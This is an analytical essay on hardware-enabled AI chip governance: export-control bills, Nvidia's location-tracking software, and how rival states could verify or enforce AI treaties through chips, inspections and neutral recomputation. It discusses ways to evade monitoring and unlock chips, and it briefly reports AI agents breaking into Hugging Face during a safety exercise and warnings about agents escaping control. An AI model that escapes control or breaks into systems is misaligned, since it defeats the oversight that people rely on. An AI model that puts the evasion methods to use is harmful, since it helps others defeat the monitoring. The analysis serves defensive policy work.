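Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026. The bill would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps reveal illegal diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's definition, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these measures and would have to impose the requirement within a year of the bill becoming law.

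Some news reports overstate the bill by calling it a mandate for location tracking. According to ZDNet Korea, it doesn't require companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown, existing business practices can count as security mechanisms, and Commerce can waive parts of the rules. An inventory might be enough to comply. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes a good practical objection that "periodic" audits need not be random. A buyer who knows the date can move evidence off the site before the inspectors arrive.

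On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put the bill into the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, which also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Lau and colleagues had described the November draft of the AI Overwatch Act as a permanent ban on the most advanced chips, so its terms may have changed during negotiations.

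In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, one generation older than Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that 25% would go to the United States. By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes mixed signals about the government's goals, since Commerce reopened sales while Congress was considering limits on remote access.

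Commerce acted on remote access itself in November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A reseller with a Malaysian office told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks faced additional compliance requirements. Location checks could reduce that burden by letting honest owners prove that their chips haven't moved, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest.

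### Nvidia's location software

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for confirmation.

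Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which monitors more than 100,000 accelerators, is better evidence. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software assesses location from server data and communication delays. An Nvidia official quoted by The American Bazaar compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based location services, which may be enough to identify a country but probably not a building.

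Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is feasible, but it isn't necessarily secure. The customer installs it on the server, where it reads data from the accelerators and sends it to Nvidia. Nvidia says accelerators can sign evidence of their identity and firmware, which the service checks daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence supports this signed evidence only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. It can monitor older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but without signed evidence the verifier has to trust a computer that the customer controls.

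A smuggler can remove the software, but the seller would notice that some accelerators had stopped reporting and could ask to see them or refuse further deliveries. The arrangement therefore depends more on commercial pressure than on tamper resistance. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty.

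### Kill switches and backdoors

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a reduced-performance chip made for the Chinese market. According to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*, Nvidia denied that its products contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware. It made a similar denial when it presented its monitoring software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that the software only monitors GPUs, so Nvidia couldn't use it to switch off accelerators that turned up in China.

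Nvidia's distinction between observing a chip and controlling it is a good defence of location checks, because a chip can sign a random number without accepting any command from outside. But expiring licences do give an authority control, since it can disable the chips within days by not renewing them. A foreign hospital or ministry that bought such chips would depend on the authority's goodwill. Requiring signatures from several countries would reduce that dependence, but a seller's government might not want to share the decision.

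Critics also fear that attackers could exploit a channel built for controlling chips. With a licensing system, an attacker could disable the chips by destroying every copy of the signing key, or stop them temporarily by cutting their communications for long enough. The backups and emergency deliveries that Petrie proposes limit the damage but leave a point of failure that an ordinary chip doesn't have. The danger is greatest where one authority licenses a whole country's chips.

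A smaller weakness of location software is that the data it sends to Nvidia include power use and network activity, which could reveal when a customer is training a model. Nvidia has published the code that customers install, so they can check what it sends, but not what happens to the data afterwards. A rival state may reject chips that use this software for that reason alone. This would be a setback for the seller's government if it wants that state to remain dependent on American chips, but would matter little if it would rather not sell to that state anyway.

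### When weak protection is worth having

Weak protection is useful if the sale would go ahead anyway and the alternative is a signed promise. Suppose a government allows the sale of 100,000 accelerators to companies in third countries, and smugglers divert 10% of them (these figures are invented). Location checks that prevent half of this smuggling would reduce the loss from 10,000 chips to 5,000. Even checks that a national laboratory can defeat could achieve this, because they only have to make smuggling harder for some of the people who do it now.

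They also make it harder for a seller to claim ignorance. A June 2026 letter to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee, notes that several export rules depend on what a person knows about a product's use and user. A seller learns little from a declaration on file, but would need an explanation if 500 accelerators all stopped replying in the same week. Even successful evasion may require technicians who can copy keys, and any of them could report it. A bill that had passed the Senate by mid-2026 would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected.

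The benefit disappears if the government responds by approving many more sales. At a 5% diversion rate, smugglers would obtain 15,000 of 300,000 accelerators, compared with 10,000 under the old system of paper declarations. Halving the rate lets the government approve twice as many sales before diversion exceeds the original figure. The calculation also assumes that the safeguard keeps working as smugglers learn how it operates.

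Direct sales to a rival state are riskier. Suppose the United States sold China the 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved, with a firmware limit on networking, and there was a 10% chance that someone would find a flaw that removed the limit from every chip. The average loss would be 88,000 chips, but if someone found the flaw, the United States would lose control of all 880,000. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, they could together perform 10^26 FLOP in about 32 hours. A sales ban avoids exposing hundreds of thousands of chips to a single flaw, although smugglers will still get some chips into China and Chinese buyers will turn to other suppliers.

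Promising export exemptions for chips with security features gives manufacturers a commercial reason to develop better protection, as CNAS intended, but also a reason to exaggerate how well it works. The government could first require the features on chips it would have let companies export anyway, and relax export limits only after independent testers had tried to break the features. If it relaxes the limits too early, it can stop further sales, but buyers will keep the chips they already have.

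## Agreements between rival states

A treaty between the United States and China to limit AI training would need more secure chips than export controls do. A government that restricts chip exports usually trusts the chips' maker and can punish a reseller. Under a treaty, each country would have to rely on chips in the other's data centres to verify compliance. The state holding the chips could use its laboratories and spies to defeat their safeguards, and its own courts would be unlikely to punish it. Each side would also suspect the other's manufacturers, since Washington can put pressure on Nvidia and Beijing on Huawei. If a forbidden model gave its owner a decisive military advantage, one undetected violation could settle the rivalry before the other side responded.

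### What states might ask of the chips

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, from the April 2025 flexHEG series, Aarne and Petrie discuss agreements between rival states and consider four dangers: malicious use of AI by rogue groups, loss of human control over advanced systems, unsafe military AI, and a sudden shift in the balance of power. They don't assign a security level to each use of the chips, so the last column below is inferred from what they say could go wrong.

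| Use | What the chips would do | Security that the use assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting how a developer trained a model | Sign statements about its size, data and test results | Keys that a state can't extract |
| Testing a finished model | Run agreed safety tests on a few trusted chips | The same, plus proof that the tested model is the one in use |
| Keeping a powerful model from leaking | Refuse to send its weights to chips outside the system | Protection against the opening of even one chip |
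| Capping training everywhere | Block training runs above the limit | Protection for thousands of chips, and control over chips without guarantees |
| Giving rivals a veto | Stop when another bloc withholds a licence | Chips that a state can't unlock before others respond |
| Restraining military drones | Enforce human control of the drone | A chip that the army can't replace in wartime |

Testing finished models needs the fewest chips, so Aarne and Petrie suggest it for when guaranteeable chips are scarce. The veto would give a state that is behind in AI some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Aarne and Petrie call the military use quite speculative, partly because an army at war could swap the chip for an unrestricted one.

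Some promises are too broad for any chip to verify. A leading state might prefer to keep its lead and promise only that its AI won't undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. According to Aarne and Petrie, checking that promise would eventually require other states to monitor the leading state's entire research system for unforeseen weapons. A weaker state would probably rather negotiate a cap on everyone's AI while it still has the bargaining power to get one.

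### Agreements that verify and agreements that enforce

In a verification agreement, each state uses the chips to prove that it is following the rules, and the others retaliate if it stops. The chips themselves don't block any work. In a ruleset agreement, they block forbidden work, and changing the rules requires signatures from most or all of the members.

A state can leave a verification agreement overnight with all its computing power available, but so can its rivals. Leaving a ruleset agreement is much slower, because the state has to break its chips' security or make new chips. One state could secretly find a firmware flaw that frees all its own chips from the rules. If updates need its signature, it could then block the repair and leave its rivals bound by rules it no longer follows. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make enforced rules unacceptable to major states.

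They compare the incentives with a simple model. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing it is worth 0. A race has a probability *c* of ending in catastrophe for both sides, which is also worth 0. If there is no catastrophe, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability *q*. Breaking the agreement doesn't pay when

*W* × (1 − *c*) × *q* < 1.

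If *W* is 1.5 and *c* is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as *q* is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie expect a verification agreement to keep *q* fairly close to 50%, because the other side can start racing as soon as it detects the violation. A secret way around enforced rules could raise *q* much further. If *q* were 90%, the agreement would be stable only if both states put *c*, the risk of catastrophe, above 26%.

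The result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. If *W* is 2 and *c* is still 10%, a state gains by breaking the agreement once *q* exceeds 56%. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie concede is unrealistic and makes racing look less attractive than it is. They also write that cooperation is stable for any *q* if *c* exceeds 1/*W*, but their own formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*W*. When *W* is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% rather than 67%, so the agreement is stable over a wider range of *c* than they state.

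### The argument for chips that nobody can break

The case for accepting only near-tamper-proof chips rests on five premises:

1. A state can afford almost any attack on a chip.
2. It can keep inspectors away from the chips it has opened.
3. It won't fear punishment if it expects the forbidden model to protect it.
4. A single violation could do permanent harm.
5. The state could complete the violation before others could stop it.

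If all five are true, a broken seal is useless because nobody will see it in time or be able to act on it, so the chip itself has to prevent the violation. The 2024 memo that allowed no technically viable bypass rested on similar reasoning.

The premise about the state's resources is the best supported, since Petrie and Aarne thought that states could probably compromise the best current enclosures. But it also undermines the conclusion, because if a state has the resources for almost any attack, engineers may be unable to make chips that are nearly tamper-proof. The argument then becomes a case against signing the treaty at all.

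A state can refuse inspections from the start, but its rivals can then refuse to sign the agreement. If it expels inspectors later, everyone will know that something is wrong. Whether it can still finish the violation in time and escape punishment depends on what it is doing, because training a new model takes weeks or months, while misusing an existing one may take hours.

The argument also does not cover chips outside the system. Aarne and Petrie say that states could do without a register of chips only if every device were perfectly tamper-proof, the rules could always block violations, and nobody worried about accelerators without guarantees. They consider it very unlikely that all three conditions will hold when states first rely on the technology.

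### The reply from nuclear safeguards

The IAEA's inspectors count nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and return to check them. How often they return depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a bomb. The agency aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of material within a month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The seals don't have to keep the state out, as long as inspectors discover a breach early enough for other governments to act.

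Aarne and Petrie propose a similar system for chips. An international body would keep a register and inspect chips at random, along with data centres, chip factories and the machines that make chips. Tamper-resistant cameras would watch the clusters between visits. Each chip would log when it was on and off, and its owner would have to explain any gap long enough for someone to have opened the chip. Owners would send broken devices to a trusted facility for destruction, since a state could otherwise report working chips as scrap. If chips went missing, the other members could refuse to renew their licences.

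Intelligence agencies would look for signs of anything missing from the register, such as unexplained buildings with large power supplies or AI researchers who suddenly change their habits. Aarne and Petrie cite Israel's discovery of a suspected reactor in Syria as a precedent. But Israel bombed the site in 2007, before IAEA inspectors had visited it, which shows that good intelligence can lead a state to act without a treaty as well as help support one.

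The nuclear comparison works best for secret violations that need thousands of chips and take months, and Ansari's tamper-evident standard is also most convincing for these. But separated plutonium has few peaceful uses and still has to be made into a weapon, whereas an accelerator in a declared data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work in seconds. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they can't tell from the outside of a server what it computed last week, so chips need a reliable record of their work as well as seals and visits.

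### If the inspectors are expelled

In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals from its nuclear complex at Yongbyon, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The seals and cameras served their purpose by alerting other governments at once, but those governments failed to stop the programme in the almost four years they had before the test.

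A state with 100,000 accelerators might need only 12 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, as calculated earlier. A verification agreement would not stop the computation, so other states would have less than two weeks to respond. Their best response might be to start racing too, which the agreement was meant to prevent.

Chips that enforce rules would delay a state that wanted to break an agreement, even if it could eventually unlock them. In the earlier example, unlocking 10,000 chips with 57 workstations took a year. If the chips also depended on licences that rivals renewed every 30 days, the rivals could stop renewing them, and most of the chips would stop working long before the state could unlock them. A well-prepared state would develop its attack in secret and expel the inspectors only once it had 570 workstations ready. It could then unlock all 10,000 chips in about five weeks.

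The delay supports part of the case for stronger chips, but a chip only has to withstand attack for longer than the other members need to react.

### If the violation takes days

Suppose, as an invented example, that a state already has a powerful model and spends two days training it further for cyberattacks, using 500 chips. Monthly inspections would almost certainly miss it. Even if a sensor raised the alarm within an hour, governments would have to rule out a fault, agree on what had happened and decide what to do. If that took nine days, they could still stop a 50-day training run partway through, but the two-day run would already be over.

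Aarne and Petrie accept that enforced rules would be more stable than verification if a few hours of cheating could cause a catastrophe or give a state a decisive advantage, but in April 2025 they didn't find it particularly plausible that cheating could do so that quickly. Running an existing model can do harm quickly. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026. The break-in was far from a decisive military advantage, but it didn't require a new training run.

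Inspections would come too late to stop such a violation, but near-tamper-proof chips could stop it only if they could detect it. Aarne and Petrie point out that a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them, and the chip can't detect what happens to the results. Even an unbreakable enclosure wouldn't help, because nobody knows how to write a rule that distinguishes the two uses. A treaty might do better to intervene earlier, by limiting the training of such models or by keeping their weights on a small number of closely guarded chips.

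### Equipment that neither side trusts

The host and the inspectors both need to trust the equipment used in an inspection. A host that builds the equipment can rig it to give false results, and inspectors who build it can hide a transmitter in it to send out the host's secrets.

Nuclear scientists have worked on this problem for decades, because the radiation that identifies a warhead also reveals secrets of its design. Their solution is the information barrier, a device that measures the object, compares the result with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light.

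The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed the idea in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. In a related demonstration at Los Alamos in 2000, American scientists showed a Russian delegation a barrier that measured a plutonium component from a weapon. It reported whether the component met conditions such as a minimum mass, without displaying the measurements. The demonstration worked, but the three parties never put the system into use.

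Britain and Norway began building a barrier together in 2007, which brought a country without nuclear weapons into the design. They practised the inspection in 2009, with Norway as the nuclear state, Britain as the inspector and a cobalt source in place of plutonium. The exercise showed that two countries could agree on the equipment and the procedure, though as allies they had little reason to cheat each other.

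In 2016, researchers at Princeton used metal cubes in place of warheads to test a method that avoids recording the secret. The host first loads a set of neutron detectors with the negative of the image a genuine warhead would produce. When neutrons pass through an identical object, they add the missing counts, so every detector ends up with the same total, apart from random noise. A different object leaves a visible pattern. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors to use on which object, and is therefore likely to catch a host that loads a false image.

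In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser instead built a barrier using the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. The processor has only a few thousand transistors, and nobody could have sabotaged the original chips with this use in mind. The same reasoning favours making a guarantee processor with an old manufacturing process.

These experiments showed that a device can be used to answer a narrow question without revealing the underlying measurement, but not that hostile states would accept the answer in a treaty. A guarantee processor's task is also harder, because it must run for years next to a developer's most valuable secrets, under rules that change. One precaution from nuclear inspections carries over easily. The host supplies several identical devices, and the inspector chooses one at random to use and another to take home and dismantle. The host keeps the one that was used, in case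 it has stored anything.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that rival blocs could each build their own enclosure, one inside the other, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong incentive to make them secure. Aarne and Petrie wouldn't have the blocs build each other's guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to shut down its rival's chips. Doubling the protective parts might raise their cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, but they think the proposal could still be viable.

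They would also have the blocs design the enclosure together and justify every choice, because an enclosure is harder to prove sound than software is. Each bloc would have representatives in the factories. Inspectors would test one in every thousand finished devices, which gives a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered ones. They would distribute the rest to customers at random so that nobody could order a sabotaged batch.

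### Moving the checks outside the chip

The less a treaty relies on the chip, the less it matters that a state might break the chip's security. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues examine how far other methods could replace new features on the chip. They conclude that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology.

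They reach this conclusion under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can split training among small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may still have to cover.

But the headline finding covers very different kinds of agreement. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project, as well as transfers of chips or knowledge if the sender accepted the risk of misuse. Rules about what data centres compute, such as a training cap, are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. Verification for AI-enabled weapons would still be limited after those five years.

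Harack and colleagues are doubtful about adding new mechanisms to accelerators, because chip designs are secret, inspection is destructive, and old chips are replaced slowly. Separate devices could be much simpler, and rivals could make them together in an older factory. They estimate that such devices might take as little as several months of focused work.

| Method | What it can show | How a state might get around it |
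|---|---|---|
| Guarded data centres | Whether anyone has opened or moved the machines | Use an undeclared site |
| Network taps | A fingerprint of all recorded traffic | Add a hidden connection |
| Recomputation on neutral machines | Whether a recorded job was what the state declared | Keep the forbidden job out of the record |
| Power monitoring | An upper limit on computation, and signs of large secret sites | Disguise the work or spread it over small sites |
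| Human sources | Plans and hidden projects | Tell only a few loyal people |

Several of these methods work best together. In the study's scheme, equipment in the developer's data centre produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix what the data were without revealing them. The data later go, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that the rivals have built and secured together. Its machines check that the data match the commitments and follow the rules. The verifier learns the result without seeing the model or the code.

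Suppose a developer with 16,000 accelerators commits to a record of each hour's work, and the neutral data centre reruns 1% of those hours, chosen at random afterwards. On average, this takes the equivalent of 160 accelerators. If rerunning any hour of a forbidden training run would expose it, a 50-day run would almost certainly be caught, but a two-day run would have only a 38% chance of being caught. Raising that to 95% would mean rerunning about 6% of all hours, which takes roughly 970 accelerators. Different machines can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the test must tolerate small differences, and a cheat might try to hide changes within that tolerance.

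The study describes two ways to produce the commitments. The first uses the confidential computing already built into accelerators, which has looked weaker since the TEE.fail attack later that year. Harack and colleagues propose inspecting the machines and monitoring them continuously, which might stop such an attack, but the guarantee would then come mainly from the monitoring. The second puts verified hardware in the network and in enclosures around the machines. It does not depend on the accelerator's keys, but the study leaves its cost, difficulty and timetable open.

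Power monitoring is least helpful when training is spread out. At 700 watts each, 10,000 accelerators draw 7 megawatts, which is hard to hide in one building. If they are divided among 100 buildings, each site draws 70 kilowatts and looks much like any small business. Human sources could reveal such a network if enough people had to know about it. Harack and colleagues wouldn't make an agreement depend on interviews and informants alone, because people can be unreliable and may give away secrets. But they note that states could set up such measures comparatively quickly.

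Most other work from 2025 and 2026 has gone in the same direction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent approaches. Only one depends on security features built into the accelerator, while two use separate monitoring devices and three rely on people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes guarding the connections of a whole cluster, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) focuses on recording what passes through such connections. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, still gives chip attestation a central role but argues that attestation would need an international body similar to the IAEA.

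All the hardware methods outside the chip need access to the site, so a state that expels the inspectors can disconnect the taps and cover the cameras the same day. Of these tools, only a guaranteeable chip could keep restraining the state afterwards. The two approaches therefore complement each other, since outside monitoring can catch cheating while the treaty is working and the chip can slow down a state that has left it.

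### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China haven't announced any agreement that would need secure and verifiable AI chips. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

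The White House announced more details on 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington. It called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides would meet by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. Earlier discussions had covered AI agents that escape control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. It also didn't specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

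Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent, in a November speech, added the exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives the main American claim about the result, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Neither account mentions any way to check compliance.

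At the September summit, chips came up mainly as a source of conflict. Beijing objected to the new American limits on remote access, which were three days old when the presidents met. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the summit's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

Guaranteeable chips could still have a modest first use in the incident channel. If one government warns that a model has tried to escape its controls, the other may suspect a trick to make it slow down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a data centre with verifiable records could prove that the incident happened. This would be much easier than enforcing a cap on training, because only that data centre would need the chips and the government giving the warning would want to be believed. The chips would still have to make the records hard to forge,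 since a government might invent an incident to make its rival slow down.

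## What evidence would settle the question

One inexpensive attack that works can refute a security claim, but no number of failed attacks can prove one. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining as a rule that chips already enforce. The limit slowed some gaming chips when their owners used them for mining. Nvidia introduced it in February 2021 and accidentally released a test driver without it a month later. By May 2022, the mining company NiceHash had published software that bypassed it completely. If the limit had survived those fifteen months, that would have shown only that nobody had published a way around it.

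States make this problem worse because they keep their best methods secret, so the public record makes enclosures look safer than they are.

For software, some of the evidence can come from mathematical proof, which covers even attacks that no tester has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept, cites an American defence research project from 2013 to 2017 as evidence that programmers can write software with no exploitable bugs. He considers protection against physical and electromagnetic attacks "less clearly possible", but is still optimistic because an enclosure has a limited surface and engineers should be able to list every way information could leave it and mask each one with noise. But nobody can prove that such a list is complete, so the evidence about enclosures has to come mainly from tests.

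### What thirty failures show

Suppose that each attack has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures leave open at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

Thirty failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 10%. It takes 300 failures to lower that limit to 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

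Whether a 10% limit is good enough depends on how many chips the attacker needs. In the earlier example, each attempt cost $5,000 and each failure ruined a $30,000 accelerator. At a 10% success rate, each unlocked chip would cost $320,000. The attack would need a success rate of at least 58% to break even, so using it to unlock 10,000 chips for profit would lose money. But someone who needs only a single signing key could try it on 30 chips, for about $1 million at most, with a 96% chance of at least one success. The thirty failures behind the 10% limit might therefore be enough to support an export rule aimed at smugglers, but would be far too few for a treaty that relies on certificates.

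Real attempts are also rarely independent. If one team tries the same method on 30 identical devices and fails every time, it has learned only that this method doesn't work, so the result counts as closer to one failure than thirty. Ten failures by teams using different methods would be more informative, although they would still leave open a success rate of up to 26%.

The formula also assumes that the next attack will resemble those already tried, but a state's attack would not. The state could read the published results, discard the methods that failed, try dozens of others on spare chips, and use only the best one on its target chips. It could also wait several years for better tools.

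Tests can still help predict what a state could do if they measure how long each step of an attack takes. Suppose the fastest known method takes 40 hours per chip on a rare machine. A state with more money could buy more machines, and other governments could estimate how many it would need to unlock 10,000 chips before those governments could respond. A government could also fund a $10 million test attack, on the scale of RAND's Level 4. Nobody is likely to spend Level 5's $1 billion on a test, so claims about the most capable states will depend on extrapolation.

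### Paying people to break an enclosure

The most useful missing experiment is a funded attack on a full-size enclosure with a hot, working accelerator inside. The attackers should get the complete design, spare devices to destroy, and a large bonus for success. The designers should state the security level beforehand so that they can't lower it if the attack succeeds. Whatever the result, the attackers should publish their budget, their hours and the number of chips they ruined.

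The test should continue after the first break, because in most contexts the cost of breaking the next thousand chips matters more. A team that has opened one device could receive 30 more and a deadline. If it unlocked 27, we could be 95% confident that its success rate was above about 76%, and the attack in the example would be profitable. If it unlocked five, we could be equally confident that the rate was below about 32%, and the attack would lose money. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024), a call for flexHEG research proposals, suggested that protection against states could come from "expensive physical interventions on each chip with a high failure rate". This test would measure both the expense and the failure rate.

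Attackers should also try to falsify the records. Petrie and Aarne ask how hard it would be to falsify the record of a whole training run if someone could fake the data the guarantee processor reads from memory but not the network traffic it monitors. A team could investigate that on a few servers without opening an enclosure.

If a $10 million attack failed, or succeeded only slowly, a government could reasonably use the chips to block dangerous training runs by domestic companies and rely on them more heavily in exports. A successful attack that cost a few thousand dollars per chip would rule out both uses, along with any treaty that relies on the chips to restrain a state after inspectors leave.

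Prizes are a cheaper way to look for breaks. CNAS suggested starting with a public prize for flaws in the hardware security features of today's AI chips, alongside red-teaming and bug bounties run by the American cybersecurity agency. A prize costs its sponsor little if nobody wins, but an unclaimed prize is only weak evidence that a chip is secure. A team that expects to spend $200,000 for a 5% chance of success needs a prize of $4 million to break even. A smaller prize will mostly attract people who already have an attack, and they may earn more by selling it in secret. The prize's scope also matters, since one with the same exclusions as Intel's and AMD's threat models would have paid nothing for TEE.fail.

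Prizes are therefore better at ruling out uses than at supporting them. If someone won a prize by removing a licence check from existing firmware, governments would know not to rely on that check for exports to a rival.

### What a certificate would have to add

A certificate spares each buyer from repeating the tests. To be useful for guaranteeable chips, an adapted FIPS 140-3 would have to require an opened device to stop computing as well as erase its keys. Laboratories would have to test the device at full power and measure how much faster the second and third breaks are than the first. CNAS wanted NIST to lead a government working group and publish technical standards and reference designs. The Commerce Department could then vary its export licences by destination and the chip's security features.

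The laboratory should choose its samples from ordinary deliveries, because a chip maker could otherwise submit unusually well-built devices. In the comparable Volkswagen scandal, which Petrie and Aarne mention, dozens of employees were involved in modifications that let cars pass emissions tests they should have failed.

A good certificate would support uses in which courts and inspections back up the chip, such as protecting a cloud customer's model or reporting to a domestic regulator. It couldn't show that a chip is secure enough for a treaty, because certifiers test against known attacks and have far smaller budgets than states. Failing certification would rule a chip out for treaty use, because it would show that the chip can't withstand even known attacks.

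### Testing the factory and the data centre

In the trojan tests so far, the red team altered design files, not the manufactured chips. In a more realistic test, a factory would make some altered chips and some clean ones without telling the inspectors how many were altered. The red team would use look-alike cells in one round and change the doping of transistors in another. If the inspectors found trojans in 29 out of 29 altered designs, we could be 95% confident that their detection rate was above 90%. The clean chips would show how often the inspectors raise false alarms.

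The test should use an old manufacturing process if the guarantee processor is a separate chip made that way, but it has to use current chips if the processor is part of the accelerator. Photographing a whole accelerator could take decades, so inspectors would have to concentrate on a few critical circuits and might miss a trojan elsewhere. Good results would support using the guarantees in treaties and wherever else the verifier distrusts the manufacturer. Poor results would rule out relying on a processor from a rival's factory and push the two sides towards using one processor each. The results would matter little to a regulator who trusts the manufacturer and worries only about the chip holder.

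Data on false alarms would be the easiest evidence to collect. A data centre could install the enclosures with the destructive response disconnected, then record and investigate every alarm. If 1,000 enclosures ran for four months without a false alarm, the rate would be below about one per enclosure in 100 years, with 95% confidence. The radio system's ten-day test used one server. Even with no false alarms, a test of that size could only show that the rate was below about 110 a year. The data centre trial should last at least a year, though, because temperatures and workloads change with the seasons.

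The same trial could record how often technicians need to open an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne say uncertainty about maintenance could delay integration, and their main figures come from Meta's 54-day training run. They also want maintenance procedures that nobody can use to disguise tampering, which testers could check by asking some technicians to tamper with the chips during repairs. A destructive response would be practical for domestic enforcement and treaties if false alarms and repairs were rare, but if they were common, enclosures could only erase keys, which could still protect a cloud customer's model.

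### A joint exercise between rivals

If American and Chinese laboratories jointly attacked the enclosures and failed, that would prove little about whether the enclosures are secure enough for a treaty, because each side would have a reason to fail on purpose. If a Chinese laboratory found a weakness in the enclosures that would restrain Chinese chips, Beijing might prefer to keep it secret and use it later. A successful joint attack would still be convincing evidence that the enclosures are insecure.

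The United States and China would do better to carry out only part of the work together. Both sides could review the design, watch the manufacturing and choose devices at random, much as Britain and Norway agreed on equipment for inspecting warheads. Each side would then take its devices home and attack them in its own classified laboratories, so neither would have to believe the other's results. If the American laboratory defeated the enclosure, the United States should assume that China could too, and could refuse to rely on it without revealing the method. If the laboratory failed after a serious effort, the United States would have much better evidence of the enclosure's security than any public test could provide.

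The joint part could include a search for sabotage. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in designing the enclosure might make it vulnerable to a specific kind of laser attack. One side could plant such weaknesses in some devices and the other could look for them. If most went unnoticed, the two sides would have a strong reason to build separate enclosures, one inside the other.

### What the funding has produced

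The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set a goal of "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. It rated the components from 2 to 6 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in use. The goal was to bring every component to at least 7, a prototype that works in realistic conditions.

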